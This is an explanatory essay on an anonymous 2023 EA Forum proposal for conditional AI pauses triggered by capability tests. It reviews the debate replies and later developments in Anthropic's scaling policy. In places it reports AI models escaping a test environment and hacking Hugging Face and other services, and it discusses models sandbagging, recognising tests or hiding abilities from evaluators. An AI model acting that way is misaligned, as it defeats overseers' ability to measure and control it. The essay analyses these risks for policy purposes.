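# AnonResearcherMajorAILab's case for conditional AI pauses

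## What the post proposed and the debate it joined

Someone using the name AnonResearcherMajorAILab posted the essay "Aim for conditional pauses" on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 September 2023. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The essay's author wanted governments to commit in advance to a conditional pause, under which AI companies must stop making their models more powerful when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, and may resume once they show the risk is handled. Most campaigners at the time wanted an unconditional pause, a ban on building models above a fixed size or power, regardless of what tests of those models would show.

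### The pause debate

The debate followed an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. About 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought the letter was unlikely to stop anything, but it had drawn a lot of attention to the strategy of slowing AI down. He invited eleven people, whom he did not expect to agree, to debate that strategy on the forum, starting with three posts on 16 September and continuing at about one a day.

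They didn't. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, the debate's closing summary, reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and that they still could not settle what "pause" meant. Nobody would defend the letter's six months, although several participants had signed it. The positions on offer were roughly these:

- David Manheim wanted a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with a pause to cover the time it takes to set one up.
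- Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, put the burden of proof on the pausers and argued that enforcing a moratorium would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.
- Thomas Larsen wanted governments to have visibility into AI development and brakes they could apply, without calling for a pause right away.
- Zach Stein-Perlman worked through the technical factors that make a slowdown more or less useful.
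- Rob Bensinger defended a total stop.
- Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, was unsure about a brief pause and worried more that a pause might never end, as the moratoriums on human cloning have not.
- Holly Elmore argued for taking the case to the public, and was already leading protests.
- Quintin Pope thought the main danger was AI concentrating power in a few hands, and judged policies by that.
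- Remmelt, a forum member, pointed to other communities that also want to stop large technology companies from scaling up unsafe AI.

AnonResearcherMajorAILab posted near the end of the debate and so could answer all the earlier posts. The EA Forum's index page for the event, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, lists the post with 100 points from readers' votes, compared with 141 for Belrose's and 263 for Elmore's.

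### The author and the two claims

West lists the author among the participants as an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. In the post and the comments under it, the author writes as someone who does safety research there, and refers to advocates who tell people that "the work I do isn't helping". Nothing more about the author is public.

One commenter objected to the author's anonymity, writing that a person drawing a good salary from a major lab was likely to be biased, and asked why the author would not give a name. The author left the exchange at that point, complaining that every one of the commenter's messages had misread something, and never answered the question about bias. The question is fair, because a conditional pause lets labs go on training for now, which suits the people who work at them. But the author was also willing to criticise the labs. When another commenter suggested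 that they care more about beating competitors and attracting investment than about doing good, the author said this was "definitely" true of at least Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and arguable for Anthropic. Most of the post is argument that readers can check without knowing who wrote it. The conflict of interest matters more where the post relies on the author's judgement of the labs rather than evidence, as with the claims that the best research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) happens inside the labs and that the leading companies care enough about safety not to game a rule in the short term.

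The author believes with moderate-high confidence that it is better to aim for a conditional pause than an unconditional one. The author also believes, with moderate confidence, that building significant public pressure for any pause would be bad because the labs would then put their effort into looking safe. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency for people to pursue a measure once it becomes a target and neglect what it was meant to track.

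Most of the post's argument is about its first claim, which compares two kinds of pause. Much less of it is about the case for pausing at all. The author noticed this after reading the other contributions, having not expected so much opposition to a moratorium of any kind, and wished the post had also argued against having no pause.

### Five options

To decide what to aim for, the author lists five goals for the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The author asks how good achieving each goal would be, setting aside at first whether the world could achieve it.

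Under *full steam ahead*, companies scale up as fast as they can, run safety tests only where these don't interfere, and publish their models so that outside talent can help. The author thinks this would drastically increase existential risk. *Iterative deployment* is how society handles most new technologies: release them, watch for harm, design fixes, and keep a way to withdraw a release that goes badly. It improves on full steam ahead because people could catch problems while they are still small, but only if fixes for today's models keep working on much stronger ones. The author believes they could, knows that others doubt it, and declines to argue the point.

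The author ranks the *conditional pause* well above iterative deployment, but adds that a lot depends on the details of the regulation. The author considers the *unconditional temporary pause* "clearly inferior" to the conditional pause, and can't decide whether it is better or worse than iterative deployment.

An unconditional temporary pause needs a ceiling, usually on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A fixed ceiling gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with less. The post takes its rates of improvement from the research group Epoch's trends dashboard as it stood in 2023. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability 2.5-fold a year, and better hardware cut the price of each unit of compute 1.32-fold. Together, they cut the cost of reaching that level 3.3-fold a year, or about 10.9-fold over two years, so the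 ceiling has to drop roughly tenfold every two years to give the same protection. If the cheapest dangerous training run costs $100 million when the pause begins, at these rates it would cost about $9 million two years later and under $80,000 after six.

The tenfold figure applies to a ceiling set in money. The post doesn't distinguish this from a ceiling set in compute, which would have to fall only about sixfold every two years to offset better algorithms. Cheaper hardware would still increase the number of people who can afford to break a compute ceiling. The rates also come from a period when companies were racing, and a ban on the largest models would prevent some of the experiments that produce better algorithms, though Alexander expected that effect to be very slight. Either way, the author thinks the pause can end only when governments replace it with some other regime or when the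 ceiling falls so low that somebody ignores the law and builds AGI.

The fifth option, an *unconditional permanent pause*, would ban all progress towards AGI, including new model designs and training methods, better chips, and even the study of how existing models behave. The author tentatively ranks it best of the five, tied with a variant that adds a tightly controlled government project to build safe AGI. This praise does not extend to another variant, which starts as a temporary pause and turns to extreme surveillance once the ceiling is very low. The author thinks the basic version would not need a police state. Inspectors would watch research groups, publications and large computing clusters, and the author thinks it very unlikely that a few people could build AGI in a basement.

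The author ranks a permanent halt first but dismisses it in one sentence, citing "widespread consensus" that it is not a realistic option. The comparison was supposed to set feasibility aside at this stage, yet the author rejects the option ranked best on merit because it is infeasible. The author offers no argument here to convince someone like Bensinger, who wanted a total stop, that it can't happen.

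The permanent halt scores so well partly because a world able to agree on one could probably also solve its other large problems, and would then need AGI less urgently. That ability is a feature of such a world rather than an effect of the halt. In a footnote on how long pauses would last, the author sets aside this same kind of consideration as no guide to decisions. Without it, the permanent halt may still rank first, but by a smaller margin.

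### How a conditional pause would work

Governments would write the rule into regulation before any model reached the danger point. Developers would keep training new models as usual and put each of the strongest ones through a set of fairly standard capability evaluations. These test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, so a model that could copy itself onto other machines would count as dangerous even if it had never tried.

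The author insists that the tests come after training, and this is the main disagreement with Manheim. If a company had to prove a model safe before training it, there would be no model to examine. The company could then either never train the model, which would amount to an unconditional pause, or get permission by lying.

The post's trigger for a pause draws on 2023 tests by ARC Evals (later renamed METR) of whether models could act and copy themselves without help. The tests split that ability into subtasks. In the post's example, a developer has to pause once its model can do 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability. In the comments, the author mentions twelve ARC Evals tasks, which would put the threshold at ten tasks, rounding up.

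A model can cross that line well before it can reliably copy itself. Suppose copying itself required completing all ten of those tasks in a row, with an independent 80% chance of success at each. A single attempt would then succeed about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and less often if it also required the two tasks the model can't do reliably. The author wants this sort of margin in the rule. But the margin is smaller than the 11% suggests because software can try again, and twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The margin also disappears if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could.

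Once a model crosses the line, its developer has to stop improving capabilities. Safety work continues, and the developer may resume when it has produced enough evidence that the danger will not arise. The author doesn't say how much evidence is enough or who would judge it, though the proposal depends heavily on both. The comments add that algorithms keep improving during a pause, so a model below the line in January may be above it by December, once outsiders have found better ways to use it. The author would therefore keep testing the strongest existing models throughout, tighten the controls if those models improved, and withdraw released models that outsiders had pushed over the line. That rules out publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), since anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.

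A conditional pause can start without any official declaring an emergency. The author contrasts this with Larsen's proposal, under which a government holds brakes in reserve and must decide to use them. In a conditional pause, stopping is the expected result of building stronger models, and the developer has to earn the right to resume. The closest existing practice in September 2023 was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published document tying the safeguards it must have to the abilities of its models. Anthropic published the first one that month, and the author welcomed it in the comments as a commitment to a conditional pause.

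The author gives weight to two objections, both of which apply in some degree to any pause. One is compute overhang. Chips keep getting faster and cheaper while large training runs are stopped, so computing power builds up unused. When the pause ends, every company uses the accumulated improvement at once, AI ability jumps, and people face in one step a change they would otherwise have had months or years to study. The other is the racing objection, that those who pause lose ground to those who don't. The latter are likely to be less careful, whether they are a rival country outside the agreement or a company willing to cheat. The author thinks both problems are real but less serious than carrying on with a model that looks as if it could be very dangerous.

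Alexander classed the post under the "Surgical Pause", his term for a pause that tries to limit these costs through its timing and length. Development would stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and for slightly less time than the nearest rival would need to catch up. He pointed out that a leading lab could in theory do this alone, whereas AnonResearcherMajorAILab wanted regulation. He also noted that nobody may know when that moment has come. AnonResearcherMajorAILab would use capability tests to identify it.

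## Reasons for pausing later, and the replies

A conditional pause would normally begin later than an unconditional one, because developers keep training until a model crosses the danger threshold. The author argues mainly that this delay is useful, claiming five advantages over an unconditional temporary pause: safety researchers get stronger models to study, the pause lasts longer in total, society gets practice with deployed systems, more people support the rule, and governments can adopt it more easily. Few of the debate's main participants replied directly, and most objections came from forum readers or from people who took up the same questions in 2026.

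### Stronger models to study

A pause at GPT-4 would have left safety researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to work on. The author calls access to later models "a huge boost" for many kinds of alignment research. The author at first made an exception for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, because most of that work used small models. The author then dropped the exception because the design of AI systems may change a good deal before they become powerful, and interpretability researchers would benefit from learning about the change early.

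Belrose, who opposed any pause, agreed on this point. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* lists worse alignment research among the harms of a moratorium, because researchers could test ideas only on models like GPT-4. In the comments under her post, which *Pause For Thought* summarises, she said the field had been led into dead ends by theorising before there were interesting AI systems to study. Her main example was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan objected that the book got some things right and even described something like the direction the field later took.

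Support also comes from people who want to stop much sooner than the author does. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. In the group's August proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) value a slowdown late in AI development more than an early one, partly because smarter AIs can help with the safety work.

But pausing later requires somebody to build the stronger model first. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) pointed out that thieves might steal a model's weights, and that later improvements could make the stolen model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. He concluded that training models even slightly bigger than the best of 2023 added to the risk. AnonResearcherMajorAILab's post doesn't discuss theft.

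### How long the pause would last

The second advantage is more "serial time", meaning calendar time for research in which each step has to wait for the last. The author argues in a footnote that a later pause would last longer, because the potential harms of a GPT-5 would alarm more people than those of GPT-4 did. The author is "very uncertain" about this. A world that paused at GPT-4 probably would pause for longer, the author grants, but only because such a world must already care a lot about AI risk. Someone choosing between policies can't choose how much the world cares, so the author compares the two policies with the will to reduce risk held fixed.

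One commenter replied that the cost of pausing will grow too. A government deciding whether to extend a pause weighs the cost of another month against the risk of ending the pause. The commenter thought that scaling up future systems fivefold might automate a further 1–7% of a nation's economy, which would make each month of delay look very expensive. Races between developers would also get steadily worse. So a long pause might be easiest to get early, before AI earns much. The author's argument works only if fear of AI grows faster than the perceived value of continuing, and the author discusses only the fear in the footnote.

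The author accepted that the post should have mentioned this, but still expected fear to matter more. They said governments are more averse to risk than to lost growth, and gave the COVID lockdowns as an example. They were more worried about national security, because governments might come to see powerful AI as essential to it. International agreements could perhaps overcome that, they said.

By 2026 the will to slow down had grown. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI abilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) described many people becoming far more alarmed after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. In September, Perrigo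 (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point* growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point as abilities grow and incidents continue.

The commenter also had a point. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a pause. The fear has grown as the author predicted, but so has the pressure to keep going, and it isn't yet clear that the fear outweighs it.

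### Overhang and automated research

The author expects compute overhang to do less harm under a conditional pause because progress should be slower by the time one begins. In 2023, companies could multiply their spending on AI because they had started from so little, and the author thought they would eventually be unable to keep doing so. A commenter replied that AI that automates AI research could instead speed progress up. If a pause kept that ability from being used, a great deal of progress could follow very quickly once the pause ended. The author answered that, unless alignment improves a lot, the pause should begin well before AI can automate research.

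*Pacing the Frontier* casts doubt on that order. According to its signers, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't exist yet. This doesn't refute the author's prediction, which was about a world with the rule in force, but a rule adopted now would start in roughly the situation the commenter described. Progress hasn't slowed either. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on the statement that "the pace of progress is itself accelerating". Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, called the recent pace a shock.

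*We're Not Ready* describes how an early pause could also create an overhang. Karnofsky feared that campaigners who asked for a full pause in 2023 might get only a temporary ban on large training runs, while work continued on better algorithms, improvements to finished models and new chips.

### Practice, support and ease of adoption

The third advantage the author gives for pausing later is that people learn from using stronger models. This helps most with misuse and with structural risks, which come from the way AI changes society rather than from a single failure. Some safeguards, such as software that looks for unusual patterns of use, also work better with real usage data.

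A rule like this could reduce that practice. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) discussed a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. He worried that companies would respond by releasing fewer models and avoiding tests in which a model might behave badly. AnonResearcherMajorAILab's rule tests the strongest models whether or not a company releases them, which makes this less of a problem, but a company could still run fewer of the more revealing tests.

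The remaining two advantages are political. The author says most people can accept the principle "if an AI system would be very dangerous, don't build it", but they disagree about when to count a system as plausibly very dangerous. "Anything more powerful than GPT-4" is at the strict end of the range. Opposition shrinks as the condition becomes less strict and more obviously tied to harm. A later pause is also easier to adopt because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

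Both of these arise because the rule requires no sacrifice until later. Westover considers this a weakness. He argues that a company's promise to stop when things get dangerous is hard to believe, while a company that stops now gives something up, which shows other companies and countries that it is serious. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a related point about pauses that are conditional in a different sense, where a company stops only if its rivals do. He doubts that companies would find these easier to accept than a plain pause, since they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. A test score is less ambiguous than a rival's intentions, but the evidence needed to end the author's pause might be no clearer than those intentions.

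### What an unconditional pause does better

The author concedes four advantages to the unconditional pause. It is simpler to explain, which the author calls a big advantage because a public campaign can convey only about five words. The author opposes such campaigns, so this concession does little to weaken the post's argument. An unconditional pause is also easier to implement correctly, but governments routinely run regulations far more complicated than a conditional pause. It is harder to game, which might matter a lot in the long run, but the author expected the leading companies to behave in the short term, citing OpenAI's Superalignment project on controlling very capable AI and the lab leaders' signatures on a public statement about extinction risk.

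The fourth and most serious advantage of an unconditional pause is that it is less likely to start too late. The author would set the threshold for a conditional pause low enough to make the risk of starting too late tiny, for instance by pausing once a model passes ten ARC Evals tasks. A footnote makes an exception for readers who believe in a "really fast takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from being useful to outperforming people at everything.

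One commenter did believe something close to that. The commenter used a measure from the researcher Tom Davidson, the extra training compute needed to get from AI that can do about a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The commenter gave a 70% chance that this gap was between 0.5 and 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 3-fold to 300-fold. At the post's rate of improvement, 3.3-fold a year, a developer with a flat budget would cross such a gap in about one to five years, and sooner if its budget grew. The commenter's main reason was that human brains aren't that much bigger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. The commenter agreed with pausing as late as was still safe, but saw no reason to think the latest safe time was still ahead.

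The author replied with two technical ways a conditional pause could fail. A model could escape during training or testing, or it could hide its abilities from the testers. The author thought both probably required more than human ability, and called the chance that a model could do either before passing ten of the twelve tasks "negligible". The commenter added a third way, in which the pause starts on time but better algorithms soon let someone else reach the same level. The author pointed out that this threatens unconditional pauses too. The commenter agreed, but said an unconditional pause at least leaves a bigger margin.

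Their positions ended up fairly close. The commenter would probably have been happy with a very well-designed conditional pause if the people running it understood the case for a fast takeoff. They still disagreed about how much margin to leave, and the post has no calculation of this.

### Manheim on treaties and criteria

David Manheim objected that politics moves too slowly for governments to wait. A bill that passed tomorrow might not take effect for months or years. Nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to begin and another three or four to produce a treaty, and climate treaties take a decade or more to convene. Manheim had proposed a pause that would start in two years and last until there was a treaty, and he thought even that was late. He told the author that governments were already late if serious danger was near, and that they still had to begin at once if it was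 far off, because nothing would scare them into negotiating faster than usual. He didn't mind making the pause conditional, and thought the author's version might even stop development sooner than his own.

The author also wanted to start pushing immediately, but for a conditional pause, because it would take time to put in place. The call for an unconditional pause baffled the author. Manheim had said that the most urgent risks came from misuse, where people use AI to do harm. The author argued that it is much easier to tell whether a model can be misused than whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and asked why not ban the models that pose great misuse risks.

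Manheim replied that misuse and takeover can't be separated, because any general system powerful enough for that kind of misuse is also powerful enough to threaten a takeover. The author doubted this for two reasons. A model helping a criminal can reason openly about causing harm, while a misaligned model has to hide what it is doing. The criminal's model also gets help from people, so it might design a biological weapon and rely on a human to get it made and released. A model could therefore be dangerous in the wrong hands some time before it was dangerous by itself. The author also thought Manheim was contradicting himself, because Manheim had earlier called misuse the nearer risk and takeover the longer-term one.

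Manheim argued last that nobody can write a clear criterion for too much risk, because any criterion involves value judgements and nobody knows how new abilities arise. He wanted a ban on very large models until a regulator existed to evaluate them. The author answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" is also a criterion, and that better ones were already available, such as the ten-task threshold. He or she thought that threshold was too low but still preferred it to a ban based on model size.

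The author is right that both rules draw a line without knowing where the danger begins. Manheim's worry about the time before a regulator exists is harder to dismiss. Nearly three years later, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking someone to develop the tools. Lifland and colleagues now recommend something like Manheim's order of events. Their simplest option is a temporary halt to improving the strongest models, which they think the US government could impose with almost no preparation. Their ideal is a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, which is closer to the author's rule but would take longer to set up.

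### Colbourn on the burden of proof

Greg Colbourn, the commenter who questioned the author's anonymity, drew a stronger conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued that nobody can reliably judge in advance which systems will be very dangerous, and that a small error could let a lethal one through, perhaps one that escapes during training. The author replied sarcastically that, in that case, nobody could justify a pause above GPT-4 either. Colbourn answered that developers shouldn't build systems above that level, because nobody could reliably show that they would *not* be very dangerous.

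The author called this false unless "reliably" demands near-certainty. Testers were good at evaluating models of GPT-4's level, those models didn't seem able to copy themselves unaided, and the author saw no reason to expect a change with GPT-4.5. The author did think the tests were flawed, because ARC Evals hadn't been able to train the model further. Colbourn answered that, with extinction at stake, even a 1% risk of an escape was more than enough reason not to build the next model. He wanted an indefinite global stop until there was a worldwide consensus on safety or a democratic mandate to proceed, after which it would be lifted gradually to avoid a sudden jump. He made the same case in his own post, dated 12 October 2023 on the EA Forum.

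A 1% risk usually doesn't materialise, so humanity's survival as developers have gone far beyond GPT-4 is little evidence of whether Colbourn was right. A weaker point in his argument is that he treats not building as the safe choice, whereas the author thought a blanket pause would itself increase existential risk by creating an overhang and favouring careless developers. Colbourn's gradual, global stop would avoid much of that if countries agreed to it. Elsewhere in the post, the author accepts that companies should have to show that their products are safe, but doubts that this implies a pause. The author's scheme places that burden on a developer once its model has crossed the line, whereas Colbourn wanted it to apply before training.

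### The answers to Belrose, Bensinger and Barnett

The author weakly agreed with Belrose that an unconditional pause would be bad, because it would create an overhang and favour less cautious developers. The author thought both problems were smaller for a conditional pause, which would be temporary, would start when progress was slower, and could win enough support to be enforceable.

That covers only some of the harms Belrose had predicted. One was that labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. A conditional pause handles this well because it depends on what a model can do, not on its size. Another was that safety research would need government approval in case it also made AI more capable. This would still be a problem, because someone would have to decide which research could continue during the pause.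 Belrose also expected the decision to lift a pause to become a culture war, which could still happen because the author's rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

The author also couldn't see why Belrose's optimism about alignment mattered. In the author's view, a pause should be judged by whether it improves on what would have happened without one, and it can do so whether alignment is likely to go well or badly. The author concedes in a footnote that this fails at the extremes. It may also fail in less extreme cases, because if alignment is likely to go well anyway, a pause has less risk to remove but the same downsides. Manheim thought after the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions of this kind, with the optimists against pausing.

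In replying to Bensinger, the author strongly disagreed with one premise, that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI soon, humanity will almost certainly die, regardless of who builds it. The author gave no estimate or argument against it. The premise matters because it affects how much risk is added if a pause hands the lead to a less careful developer. Suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe with probability 20% and a careless one with probability 60%. Handing the lead to the careless one would then add 40 percentage points of risk. If the figures were 97% and 99%, it would add only two, and almost any delay would justify the added risk. Bensinger wanted a total stop, but his post was less rigid than the author's reply suggests, since he also thought a voluntary, temporary moratorium was obviously a good idea, though not nearly enough.

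Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would need a global police state. The author thought this was true only of a pause that let AI research and chip improvements continue. The author also thought that a world without advanced AI could keep progressing through other technologies, such as human enhancement.

Neither answer addresses Barnett's other worry, that a pause meant to be short might never end. This applies to the author's proposal too, since development resumes only when someone accepts that the danger has passed. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. *Pause For Thought* gives a good counterexample: Californians know that houses are valuable, but the state has more or less banned building them.

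### The surgical pause and the case for stopping at once

Alexander's "surgical pause" would begin at about the same point as the author's but end when a rival was about to catch up. The author's pause would last until safety evidence justified resuming, which could be long after the rival had caught up. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to pause in his way when the time came, though he found some of these promises more believable than others. The kind of regulation the author wanted would also bind the other labs in the country.

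Recent estimates suggest that a surgical pause would be too short. Lifland and colleagues think China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. (Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called a pause infeasible and undesirable.)

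The group hadn't been so sure in August. Its members all favoured aggressive slowing by the time AI could fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. They were split on whether to begin at once, which some thought clearly good and others thought neutral or only weakly good. But they listed several reasons not to wait. A government that plans to act later may change its mind, or people may agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones. An early slowdown also sets a precedent and gives institutions practice, which makes a later one easier.

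That last reason affects the author's claim about total length. The footnote compares one early pause with one late pause, but an early pause that made a later one easier to get could give more time overall. Whether it would depends on how much the early pause achieves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year if it began in January 2027, and they say a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Narrower measures would gain far less time. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous abilities by two or three days.

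The author may still have been right to prefer waiting in 2023. Westover's case for slowing down now relies partly on evidence that didn't exist then, including the Hugging Face break-in, and someone who favoured a conditional pause could decide that the condition has been met. Westover would still object to relying on a conditional pause, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the car takes longer to stop than expected.

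## Whether tests would trigger the pause and companies would obey

The author is confident in a conditional pause because they predict that some model will pass ten of the twelve ARC Evals tasks before any model can escape or sandbag its tests. This prediction does not cover institutional failures, such as a company ignoring the rule.

The ten-task trigger is only an illustration. In a footnote, the author admits that it isn't a great proposal and that better tests are available. The author also thinks the threshold could be raised a fair amount before pausing too late became a concern.

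### Would the trigger have fired?

In 2023, ARC Evals tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on the twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. No one seems to have published a recent model's results on the same twelve tasks, so when the trigger would have fired can't be established.

The test very probably would have triggered the pause by the summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had first broken out of a controlled test environment, and that they also hacked four other services. A separate OpenAI model, Astra, is even better at this kind of work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Agents like these would be unlikely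 to fail three of twelve tasks chosen to challenge the models of 2023.

If so, the author was probably right about the order of events. But the July break-in weakens the author's reason, which was that escaping a test would take superhuman ability, because these agents escaped one. Copying a model's weights to machines the developer doesn't control is harder than leaving a test environment, and it is what would defeat a pause. Still, if regulators had made the tests much harder, as the author was willing to do, the abilities that trigger a pause might now be close to those needed to escape. Evidence is also growing that models sometimes recognise tests and sometimes do worse on them than they could, so a low score is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

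A count of tasks at least gives a clear answer. Anthropic, which has used capability thresholds longer than any other company, has found clear answers hard to get. Anthropic (2026) reported, when announcing the third version of its responsible scaling policy, that some models had plainly come close to a threshold but no one was sure whether they had crossed it. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

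Counting tasks wouldn't remove this problem. Officials can always count the passes, but somebody first has to decide that ten passes mean danger, which is close to what Manheim said nobody could do.

### How much margin to leave

The commenter who expected a fast takeoff worried that even if a pause started on time, better algorithms would soon undo it. If a model triggered the pause and regulators banned training runs using more than a fifth of its compute, a permitted run could match that model after about 21 months at the post's rate of algorithmic improvement, 2.5-fold a year. The commenter added that algorithmic progress is especially difficult to monitor and compute is much easier to control.

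If regulators left a bigger margin, they would have to start the pause earlier. The commenter asked whether tests with a proper margin should already have triggered a pause in 2023.

Under the author's plan to keep testing during the pause and tighten the controls as needed, regulators have the 21 months to lower the ceiling. The plan works only if regulators can see the progress being made. The author's ban on publishing weights would not cover models whose weights were already public.

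To get reliable results, the author suggested having at least three auditors test each model and split a fee according to how much ability each could draw out of it. An auditor who went easy on a company would lose money to the others. This is a good way to discourage laziness or favoritism, but it wouldn't help if a model hid an ability from all the auditors. The commenter also worried that testers might lack the political power to stand up to the leaders of influential labs.

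Anthropic has run into both the margin problem and the effort problem. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the point where its tests raised a warning and the point where a model became dangerous. In October 2024, the company admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but nobody was being paid to show that it had.

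### Anthropic's promise to pause

The author assumed that the leading companies wouldn't game a conditional pause in the short term. One reader expected them to get their models through the tests with brittle fixes that did little for safety. The most useful evidence on this is the history of Anthropic's policy, which the author had welcomed as a commitment to a conditional pause.

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

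Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued in October 2023 that policies of this kind were "pauses done right". He wrote that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. He thought it was already possible to test what models can do, but not yet whether they would try to do harm. He wanted governments as well as companies to adopt the policies. Karnofsky also defended them that autumn, as a compromise between people who wanted to stop immediately and people who saw no danger yet.

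Critics replied that the policy bound Anthropic to very little, since it left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined. Some pointed out that tests catch only the problems somebody has thought of. Hubinger had argued that dangerous abilities tend to rise together, so measuring a few of them would be enough. One critic answered that they would stop rising together once companies tried to pass the tests, because companies would suppress the particular abilities being tested. This is Goodhart's law applied to the pause trigger, and it is a serious problem for the ten-task rule, which uses the ability to self-copy as a proxy for every other danger. A company could make its model worse at those twelve tasks and leave its other abilities unchanged.

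There was also a dispute about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, said in an interview that Anthropic had never intended to promise a pause regardless of what everyone else was doing. The 2023 text gives him little support. It said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published thirteen months later in October 2024, made this exception much wider, so that the pause the author had praised became conditional on competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

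Anthropic's conduct under the policy was mixed. In May 2025 it turned on its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution while still unsure whether its models had reached the threshold that required them. That month it also made what it called a minor revision to the accompanying security standard, narrowing it so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

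Something similar happened in February 2026 with a threshold for automating AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could double the pace of progress. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work, but a developer isn't really bound by a threshold it can move when a model gets close.

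Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that ambiguous test results had made a weak case for others to act, and that governments had been slow to act on safety while politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of protection for model weights, against the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

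Williams and Freund report two further reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

That incentive is a direct problem for the post, because the author was relying on the labs' concern for safety to outweigh it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid crossing a threshold, but ambiguous results have to be interpreted, and the company had a strong reason to prefer one interpretation.

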